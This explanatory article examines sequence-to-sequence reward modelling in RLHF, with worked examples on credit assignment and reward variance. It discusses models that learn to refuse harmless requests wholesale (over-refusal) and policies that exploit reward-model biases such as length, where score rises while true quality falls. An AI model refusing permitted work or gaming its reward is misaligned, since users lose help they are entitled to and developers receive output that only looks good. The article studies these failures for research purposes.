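# Sequence-to-sequence reward modelling with language feedback in RLHF

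## Background: how preferences train a language model

Sequence-to-sequence reward modelling is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is best known for helping turn raw language models into chat assistants. RLHF trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Usually, a second model scores each response with a single number. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing that number with text. The second model instead writes a preferred response, and the training signal comes from the places where it differs from the original. Because the proposal changes only one part of the usual RLHF procedure, this section describes that procedure first.

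Researchers developed RLHF for goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. For example, most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, though nobody has a formula for a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the modern form to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of software agents playing Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. People picked the best of four sampled responses, and researchers used their choices to train the model that supplied the reward. Most later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

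According to Lambert, RLHF is now one component of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict internet text. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example in maths. Developers use RLHF for qualities that a program cannot check, mostly style and subtler preferences about what makes a response good.

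### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ is therefore a product of many small choices:

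$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model in training is the policy, meaning the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions. The effect of an action is certain, since the new state is the old text with that token added to the end.

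Take an invented prompt: a short chat between Ana and Ben, with the instruction to summarise it. Ben has to work late on Friday, so the two of them move their dinner to Saturday. A freshly pretrained model might well respond by inventing more of the chat, because continuing text is all it has learned to do. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, corrects this with demonstrations, pairs of a prompt and a good response. Training lowers the loss

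$$-\log P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model finds the demonstrated response likely. If a demonstration had only three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product would be 0.36 and the loss about 1.02. Pushing any of the three probabilities up brings the loss down. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. (The same loss returns later in an unexpected place, since Zhou and colleagues also use it to train their reward model.)

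The next step is to collect preferences. The fine-tuned model samples two responses to the Ana and Ben prompt. One reads "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Saturday." The other reads "Ana and Ben have a friendly chat about dinner and talk through several possible plans." An annotator picks the first. The resulting preference pair contains only the prompt and the two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. It doesn't include the annotator's reason or mark the words that decided the choice.

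Annotators often rank more than two responses at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. The labels are noisy, and their trained annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The preferences used in RLHF also don't always come from humans. Zhou and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks, but for dialogue summaries they sampled responses to 2,000 prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose between them, which gave 20,000 pairs.

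The pairs then train a scalar reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, swapping the final layer that outputs token probabilities for one that outputs a score. The standard loss for a single pair, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

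This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons. It treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person would prefer the first response to the second. Suppose the reward model gives Ana and Ben's good summary a score of 1.2 and the vague one 0.2. The difference of 1 implies a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, that an annotator picks the good summary, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the good summary's score relative to the vague one's.

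The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the absolute level by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero. Their reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had labelled the training data about 72% of the time, and those of annotators whose labels were not used in training about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other, so the target is approximate even before reinforcement learning begins.

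### Training against the score

In the last stage the policy writes responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage needs no new labels. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and a frozen second copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays behind as a reference. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

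$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reward model only approximates what people want, and it was trained on a limited range of responses. Its scores are less reliable for text unlike those responses, so the objective penalizes the policy for drifting towards such text.

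The coefficient $\beta$ controls the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it change more to increase reward. Zhou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. If the policy makes a response 150 times more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty is about 0.1, since the natural logarithm of 150 is roughly 5. Whether that is large depends on the spread of the reward model's scores.

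In the work relevant here, the algorithm that adjusts the model is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains another network, called the value function or critic, to estimate the remaining reward from a partly written response. Each token gets an advantage, which is positive if the reward turns out higher than this estimate and negative if it turns out lower. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. It also clips the update. With the clipping range of 0.2 that Zhou and colleagues used, once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction from its value when the policy wrote the response, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. This keeps one batch of lucky samples from changing the policy too much.

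There is an awkward mismatch in all this. The policy acts token by token, but the scalar reward model judges only finished responses. The reward for an individual action $a_t$, taken in state $s_t$, is therefore

$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the end-of-response token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Implementations commonly apply the KL penalty at every token, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but that penalty measures only drift from the reference model. The information about human preference comes from a single reward for the whole response, given at the end. Suppose the policy writes a summary saying that Ana and Ben "move dinner to Sunday", and only the word "Sunday" is wrong. A good reward model gives the whole summary a lower score, but the policy receives that score after the full stop, and the preference reward is zero at "Sunday" and every other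 word.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens raised or lowered the reward. The critic is supposed to solve it, and over many samples it can learn that a wrong day tends to precede a low score, but it has to infer this from final scores alone. Lambert notes that RLHF implementations mostly treat a whole response as a single action and do not discount later rewards. This approach is simple and works well enough to have trained the major assistants, but it leaves room for a reward that marks the bad token directly.

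In the original paper, Zhou and colleagues print both the reward-model loss and the reinforcement learning objective in forms that differ from the standard ones, although they describe their PPO baseline as the ordinary method of Ouyang and colleagues.

### Two alternatives to PPO

PPO is expensive and fiddly, and many developers have looked for something simpler. Two of the substitutes serve as baselines in the experiments.

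Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without using a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model's probabilities to keep the policy close to that model.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples several responses to each prompt, selects the one that the reward model scores highest, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the selected responses. Zhou and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt.

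RFT and PPO both depend on a reward model, so a better one should improve either method. This doesn't apply to DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

### Critiques and corrections

If a score carries too little information, text is an obvious thing to try. This is commonly called "language feedback," a term that covers two different kinds of text. A critique comments on a response: "This doesn't give the new day, and 'several possible plans' is padding." It explains the faults but doesn't fix them. A correction is a rewritten response: "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Saturday." Because it comes without an explanation, anyone who wants to know what was wrong has to compare the two versions.

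Some training data contain both critiques and revisions. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one family of methods that trains on triples of an input, a critique of a first response, and the revised output. Other recent work uses "language feedback" to mean critiques alone. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the feedback consists of critiques that people wrote. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger model reasons at length about the merits of a text, such as a short story, before scoring it, and all of that reasoning counts as the feedback.

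Zhou and colleagues use "language feedback" in a different sense, to mean corrections written by a model rather than comments from people. Annotators still only choose between two responses, as in ordinary RLHF, although the paper's subtitle, "Improving RLHF by Language Feedback", could suggest a richer kind of human input. The difference is that the reward model learns to rewrite responses by training on those same pairs, with the chosen response as its target.

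Jiayi Zhou, Jiaming Ji, Josef Dai and Yaodong Yang, all of Peking University, released the paper as a preprint in 2024 and revised it in December 2025. The peer-reviewed version appeared on 11 April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. They ran their experiments on Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama2-7B, open models with about two and seven billion parameters, which were modest in 2024 and are now far behind the leading models.

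A policy trained on a scalar reward can learn to score well without giving people what they asked for. Earlier work tried to fix this by averaging or combining several reward models, or by adding constraints to the training. Zhou and colleagues objected that such fixes require extra annotation or a more complex training setup. They asked, "How can we provide more informative reward feedback to improve the RLHF Alignment?" and wanted an answer that would work with the preference pairs developers already have.

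## How a single score can steer training to the wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues set out to fix a failure they call biased local optimisation, in which a reward model's feedback doesn't match human preference, so the language model learns unintended behaviour and training misses its goal. In their two examples, a model trained to summarise dialogues learns to write longer summaries, and a model trained to be safe learns to refuse questions wholesale. They blame the preference data, which are noisy and sparse enough for a scalar reward model to fit patterns that have little to do with what people want.

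The term runs several problems together. "Local optimisation" sounds like training that got stuck. The definition describes a reward model that is wrong. The proposed cure, a reward for each token, is mostly a cure for poor credit assignment. It helps to keep these apart:

- The reward model may have learned the wrong preference.
- Its single number can't show which tokens mattered.
- Its scores may be nearly equal for all the responses the policy currently writes, which leaves training with almost nothing to follow.

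A wrong preference changes which policy scores best, whereas poor credit assignment and a flat reward only make the best-scoring policy slower to reach.

### A reward model that learned the wrong preference

GPT-4 labelled the dialogue-summary data and chose the longer summary in 61% of pairs, even though Zhou and colleagues had told it to pick the more rigorous and concise summary whenever both were correct and complete. Some of those choices may have been sensible, since a longer summary is less likely to leave something out. But the reward model is trained only on the choices, which don't separate length from quality.

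To see how much damage a tilt of this size could do, take an artificial case: a Bradley-Terry model whose only input is which of two summaries is longer. Let $g$ be the extra score it gives the longer one. Its average loss on this data is

$$-0.61 \ln \sigma(g) - 0.39 \ln \sigma(-g)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.61$, so

$$g = \ln\frac{0.61}{0.39} \approx 0.447$$

So far nothing is wrong. The model predicts that the longer summary wins 61% of the time, and it does. The trouble starts when a policy trains against that score. The RLHF objective with its KL penalty has a known best policy, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write as

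$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, the best policy favours the longer one by a factor of $\exp(0.447/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$ that is 1.56 to 1, or 61 to 39, so the policy would write the longer summary as often as GPT-4 chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 88 to 1. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value Zhou and colleagues used, it is about 5 billion to 1.

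The reward model is the same in all three cases, but the KL penalty for acting on it changes. Going from an even split to always writing the longer summary raises the average reward by about 0.22. At $\beta = 0.02$, the KL penalty is $0.02 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.014. With a penalty that small, even a slight preference in the labels is well worth exploiting.

Finite training doesn't reach this optimum. PPO takes small clipped steps for a few epochs, and the summaries from the ordinary PPO baseline grew by only 10 to 12%. A real reward model also scores the content, so length affects the reward only where content doesn't account for it. The figure of 0.02 is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. The calculation shows which way the reward pushes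 length and that a weak KL penalty does little to limit the push.

Newer reward models still have a length bias, but some now favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model with no length bias would pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, padded or not, but none of the five did. The oldest, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but picked the padded correct ones at a high rate. Several newer models were biased against length, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them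 on data curated to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Maths suits this test because padding an answer doesn't change whether it is correct. In summaries, the extra words may include something the reader needs, so it is much harder to tell how much of a preference for length is a mistake.

### What happens when training pushes on a flawed reward

In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off and then falls. The standard measurement dates from 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, trained a policy against the proxy, and tracked the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their finding that the gold score rose with the square root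 of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined beyond some point.

That left open how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues worked this out in a simplified model, in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move a divergence $K$ from its starting point, and the annotators have made $M$ comparisons, then the average gain in true quality obeys

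$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, $K$ or the logarithm, sets the limit. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise the ceiling and only invites over-optimisation. They checked the shape of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that it explains 97 to 99% of the variation.

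Because a logarithm grows slowly, ten times as many comparisons would justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3. The model also applies only when labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover systematic bias. Collecting ten times as many pairs in which 61% of the winners are longer would only make the 0.447 estimate more precise.

Recent training runs show the same rise and fall. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A proxy based on the same model scored each model's outputs, while a stronger Claude model served as the expert they wanted to satisfy. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. At its best, training against the proxy recovered 8% of the achievable improvement for stories and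 39% for experiment plans. In a later story-writing experiment, over-optimisation began sooner with a proxy trained only on the expert's scores than with one trained on the expert's full written reasoning.

Over-optimisation can also begin very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic. Between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, the proxy reward rose from -0.350 to -0.088 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. Those figures come from only 84 questions, so each is uncertain by several points. The comparison before and after training is much firmer. Of 320 questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007, which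 suggests that accuracy can fall sharply while the drift measured by a KL penalty is still small.

### One number for every token

Now suppose the reward model is right about everything. Learning from it can still be slow, because of where the number arrives.

Suppose the summary from the previous section, in which Ana and Ben "move dinner to Sunday", scores 0.2, while a critic that has barely begun to learn predicted 1.0 at every position. Every token then has an advantage of -0.8, so PPO lowers the probability of "Ben", "dinner" and "late" along with that of "Sunday". In summaries with the right day, the same ordinary words get a positive advantage. Over enough samples, the errors on those words cancel out while the penalties on "Sunday" add up. The policy eventually learns to avoid the wrong day, but it needs many more samples than it would if the reward identified "Sunday" as the error.

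*S2T-RLHF* (2026) puts this noise into a formula. Write $R$ for the final reward and $V(s_t)$ for the critic's estimate at position $t$. Without discounting, the advantage is $A_t = R - V(s_t)$, and its variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t) \ge \mathrm{Var}(R) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(R, V(s_t)\big)$$

Early in training, the critic's estimates hardly track the final reward, so the covariance between the two is close to zero and each token's advantage has roughly the full variance of the reward. The paper concludes that the earliest tokens get the noisiest signal. The inequality alone doesn't imply this, because its first term is the same at every position. The conclusion also requires the plausible assumption that a critic's predictions are worse when it has less of the response as input.

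This is the part of the problem that token-level rewards address most directly, and others besides Zhou and colleagues have built them. But a finer reward inherits any flaws in the preferences it is learned from. If the bias towards length carried over to the token rewards, the policy would learn faster which tokens make a summary long.

### When the reward is nearly flat

The refusal case needs a different explanation, because a model that refuses everything may do so even when its reward model scores other answers higher. In a second artificial example, a user asks a risky question, and the policy can give a harmful answer, a refusal, or an answer that is both safe and helpful. The reward model ranks these correctly, with rewards of -1, 0.8 and 1.

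Let the policy have one adjustable number for each answer, called a logit, and let a softmax function turn the three logits into probabilities. The slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of answer $i$ is then

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. A positive slope means training raises that logit. The table shows the slopes at the start, when the average reward is -0.818, and at a later point, when it is 0.784.

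| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Slope | Later probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | -1 | 0.90 | -0.164 | 0.01 | -0.018 |
| Refusal | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

At the start, both acceptable answers score far above the average of -0.818. But the refusal is nine times as common as the helpful answer, so training pushes it up about eight times as hard. By the later point, the refusal dominates and the average has risen to 0.784, which cuts the helpful answer's slope from 0.018 to about 0.002. In practice, the policy also has to sample the helpful answer before it can learn from it, and at a probability of 1%, a batch of 100 samples contains none more than a third of the time.

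This is a plateau rather than a strict local optimum, because a small shift towards the helpful answer still raises the reward. Training with exact gradients and unlimited time would reach that answer. Zhou and colleagues prove no theorem about local optima, and their name for the failure is best read as a description of how trained models behave.

In an example like this, a stronger KL penalty limits the length bias but can make the results worse by preserving refusals. At $\beta = 0.02$, the best policy gives the helpful answer roughly 2,400 times as often as the refusal. At $\beta = 0.1$, it refuses about 55% of the time and gives the helpful answer about 45% of the time, because the starting model refused nine times as often as it gave the helpful answer, and the penalty now gives that more weight than the difference in reward.

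#### Reward variance

The general result behind the plateau comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Reward variance, as they define it, is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses drawn from a particular policy. In the table above it is 0.298 at the start and 0.033 later on, and if the harmful answer disappeared altogether, leaving the refusal at 0.99, it would be 0.0004. Their main theorem sets a minimum on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. That minimum grows in proportion to

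$$\big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times longer. The theorem applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the proxy, and to any language model that picks tokens through a softmax. It assumes exact gradients and vanishingly small steps. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly once training is under way.

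Accurate reward models can still have this problem. Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. At the later point in the table, a reward model that gave the helpful answer 1 would rank all three answers correctly whether it gave the refusal 0.99 or 0.2, but the slope for the helpful answer would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.008 in the second. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a simplified policy with one logit per response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that produces it quickly.

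One experiment tested this on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. It compared six reward models that scored on the same scale. Five were trained on different mixtures of preference data, and the sixth was the true reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. Keeping the order made the squeezed model 100% accurate, but its reward variance was 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of those models worked better than training on the true reward.

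After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline.

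A further experiment used publicly available reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with it.

The answer with a probability of 0.98 in the example can stand for hundreds of differently worded refusals, as long as their scores don't vary. The example can therefore fit the refusals even though, as Razin and colleagues note, language models rarely become near-deterministic. A bigger gap is that the theorem describes the start of training, while the plateau forms partway through. The theorem makes the mechanism credible, but it doesn't show that this is what happened to the models that Zhou and colleagues trained.

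#### Other routes to refusal

There are other possible explanations. The preference labels in the safety task concern safety, and a refusal is about as safe as an answer can be. If annotators gave no credit for usefulness, the helpful answer in the example would score no higher than the refusal, and a policy that refused everything would be correctly optimizing the reward. The cause would again be a wrong preference rather than a plateau.

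Models can also learn to refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal, without any reward model. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with refusals. Those questions contain plenty of harmless wording, which the model learns to associate with refusing, so it also refuses harmless requests that share that wording. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), even models trained on correct safety labels may still reject harmless questions, and existing remedies give little insight into why.

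Refusing harmless prompts remains common in open models, though the rate varies widely. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that look risky. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts, and this rate had almost no correlation with how often a model complied with harmful requests ($r = -0.03$). Airavata-7B, the model that refused most, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. So a model can be both safe and helpful on these tests, and the top-scoring answer in the three-answer example is realistic. The audit covers no leading closed models, and it can't separate refusals that come from reinforcement learning from those that come from other training.

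### Repairs that keep the single score

These problems don't require giving up scalar rewards. Besides the ensembles and constraints already mentioned, Zhou and colleagues list averaging the weights of several models and repeatedly cleaning the preference data as remedies. They object to the extra models, training and tuning that these methods require.

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, or uses them more cautiously where they disagree. This helps with errors that differ from model to model, but not with errors they share. Ten copies of the length-only model trained on the same pairs would each learn a gap of 0.447, and their average would have the same gap. Fein and colleagues similarly object that ensembles smooth a reward overall but can't remove one specific unwanted feature. Razin and colleagues see a separate benefit in combining several reward models, which makes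 the reward less likely to be flat around the current policy. The objection that these methods take too much compute is fair for an ensemble, which has to run every member on every response, but weaker for weight averaging, which leaves a single model to run.

Constraints suit the refusal problem better. Developers can train a second reward model for helpfulness and let the training procedure adjust the weight on each reward so that neither collapses. A blanket refusal then loses points for being unhelpful. The objection partly holds here, because the second model needs preference labels for helpfulness, which pairs labelled only for safety don't have.

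The obvious way to correct for length is to subtract a penalty from the longer summary's score. In the length-only example, a penalty of 0.447 removes the bias exactly. But a penalty of 0.6 would leave a gap of 0.153 in favour of the shorter summary, and at $\beta = 0.02$ the best policy would then favour it by about 2,000 to 1. To keep the odds below 2 to 1 in either direction, the penalty would have to be within 0.014 of 0.447. These figures again describe the theoretical optimum, not a real run, but they suggest why corrections for length so easily turn into a bias for brevity.

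A penalty meant to fix one problem can also create a new one. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a length penalty of increasing strength. Average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers' explanation is that a policy penalized for length drops hedges first, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score it poorly.

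They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others measured an improvement in the trained policy but didn't check whether training had increased another bias. The rest never measured the policy's true quality. They propose tracking several biases at once in the trained policy's responses, and by that standard none of the 30 has shown that it removed a bias rather than replacing it with another.

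A cheaper method edits the reward model from the inside. Fein and colleagues take the activations, the internal numbers a network computes, for padded and for concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$ that stands for length. For any new response with activations $h$, they remove the part lying along that direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

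This method needs no retraining, no second reward model and little labelled data. In the older DeBERTa model, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test for reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Using the edited reward models to pick the best of 64 responses improved results for four of the five models on a measure that controls for length. The method doesn't work for every bias. Removing a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other drawback.

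*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) builds on the variance theorem to address flat rewards, adjusting a given reward model's scores to spread them out. That should shorten a plateau, but it would also speed up training towards any mistakes in the scores. Developers can instead retrain the reward model on fresh responses as the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), citing Gao and colleagues, reports that such retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

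Zhou and colleagues' objection that these repairs take a lot of resources therefore holds for only some of them. The activation edit takes few, but it came out after their paper. They give no other argument against the alternatives, and none of the baselines in their experiments had an ensemble, a length correction or a separate reward for helpfulness.

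## Training a reward model to rewrite answers

Zhou and colleagues propose a sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) reward model that takes a response as input and outputs text, rather than a score as a scalar reward model would. It should improve a poor response and reproduce a good one unchanged.

Each preference pair supplies two training examples, both with the chosen response $y_w$ as the target. In correction mapping, the model reads the prompt $x$ and the rejected response $y_l$. In identity mapping, it reads the prompt and the chosen response itself. The loss for the pair adds the two:

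$$-\big[\underbrace{\log P(y_w \mid x, y_l)}_{\text{correction mapping}} + \underbrace{\log P(y_w \mid x, y_w)}_{\text{identity mapping}}\big]$$

Each term is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, except that the model's input includes a response as well as a prompt. For Ana and Ben's chat, correction mapping trains the model to turn the vague summary about "several possible plans" into "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Saturday." Identity mapping trains it to return the second summary unchanged.

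The paper's appendix shows four outputs from a model trained on safety data. In one example, the reward model replaced a 53-word response to a prompt about how to carjack someone, which gave instructions, with "Carjacking is a serious crime and should not be attempted by anyone." In another, it replaced a plan for stealing food from a closed restaurant with "That is not advisable."

The other two responses were acceptable, and the model copied them. One tells a user who wants the home address of a company's founder that the address can't be located. The other says it is never okay to slap a woman, and the copy repeats a misspelling ("Slapings") that a newly written answer would be unlikely to contain.

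The copying looks sound, but the corrections are less reassuring. Both are short, and "That is not advisable" is close to the blanket refusals that Zhou and colleagues set out to prevent. The answer about the private address is a refusal, though a reasonable one. Four selected cases can't show how often the model replaces a harmful answer with one that is both safe and useful.

### Why the loss needs both terms

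A model trained only on identity mapping could bring its loss close to zero by copying its input. It would return the carjacking instructions word for word, because none of its training inputs would have needed changing.

A model trained only on correction mapping would have no examples of inputs it should leave unchanged, so it would tend to rewrite good summaries along with bad ones. Because the training signal comes from the differences between a response and its rewrite, the policy would then lose reward for words that needed no correction.

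During training, no label tells the model whether the response it is reading was chosen or rejected. It has to work this out from the text, and that is how it learns the preference. A short calculation shows what it would learn in the ideal case. Suppose both responses in every pair are independent samples from one model, $\pi_0$, and let $p(z \succ y)$ be the chance that an annotator prefers $z$ to $y$. Whenever a response wins its comparison, the target for that input is the response itself. Whenever it loses, the target is its rival. A model that fitted these examples perfectly would therefore have

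$$P(y \mid x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big[p(y \succ y')\big], \qquad P(z \mid x, y) = \pi_0(z \mid x)\, p(z \succ y) \quad \text{for } z \ne y$$

The first formula gives the probability that the reward model copies a response unchanged, which equals the response's win rate against a random rival. If a summary beats 80% of its rivals, the model would return it unchanged 80% of the time. The second formula gives the probability of each possible correction. These formulas don't appear in the paper, and a real network would only approximate them.

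The seq2seq loss trains the model to imitate chosen responses, but has no term that directly lowers the probability of rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry loss, by comparison, consists entirely of a contrast between the two. The seq2seq dataset as a whole still provides this contrast, because good responses are more often targets to copy and bad ones are more often inputs to correct.

Training a reward model to rewrite answers is still an indirect way to learn a preference, because every word of the chosen response counts towards the seq2seq loss. In the Bradley-Terry loss, whatever the two responses have in common tends to cancel out. Suppose a partly trained model gives "Saturday" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 14 words in the good summary a probability of 0.9, counting each word as one token. "Saturday" then adds 0.69 to the loss and the other words add 1.48, so about two-thirds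 of the loss comes from words that may have had nothing to do with the annotator's choice.

A model can also lower the correction loss a good deal by ignoring the rejected response and learning to write good answers from the prompt alone, which would be ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The experiments have no baseline trained this way, so it is hard to tell how much the rejected response helps.

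### Pairs that aren't edits

For the safety task, Zhou and colleagues took 26,000 pairs covering 3,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with human preference labels. For dialogue summarisation, they took 2,000 prompts from DialogSum, a collection of conversations. The fine-tuned starting models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting 20,000 pairs. For the third task, summarising Reddit posts, they used the existing human preferences in the TL;DR dataset.

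Each pair gives two examples, so the safety data yield 52,000 and the dialogue data 40,000. There are about nine pairs per prompt for safety and ten for dialogues, so many responses probably appear in several pairs, preferred in some and rejected in others. The model is then trained on the same input with conflicting targets. In the ideal case this is useful, because the mixture of targets sets the copying rate. But the examples cover only a few thousand prompts, which is not much for learning when a response needs correcting.

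The bigger problem is that the starting model wrote the two dialogue summaries in each pair separately, so the "correction" may be a completely different answer rather than an edit. Suppose the policy writes "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Sunday." The smallest correction changes "Sunday" to "Saturday", but the preferred summary in the data might be "Dinner moves from Friday to Saturday because Ben is working late." Nearly every word differs from the word in the same position in the original, so a method that derives its reward from such differences could treat "Ben" as a mistake along with "Sunday".

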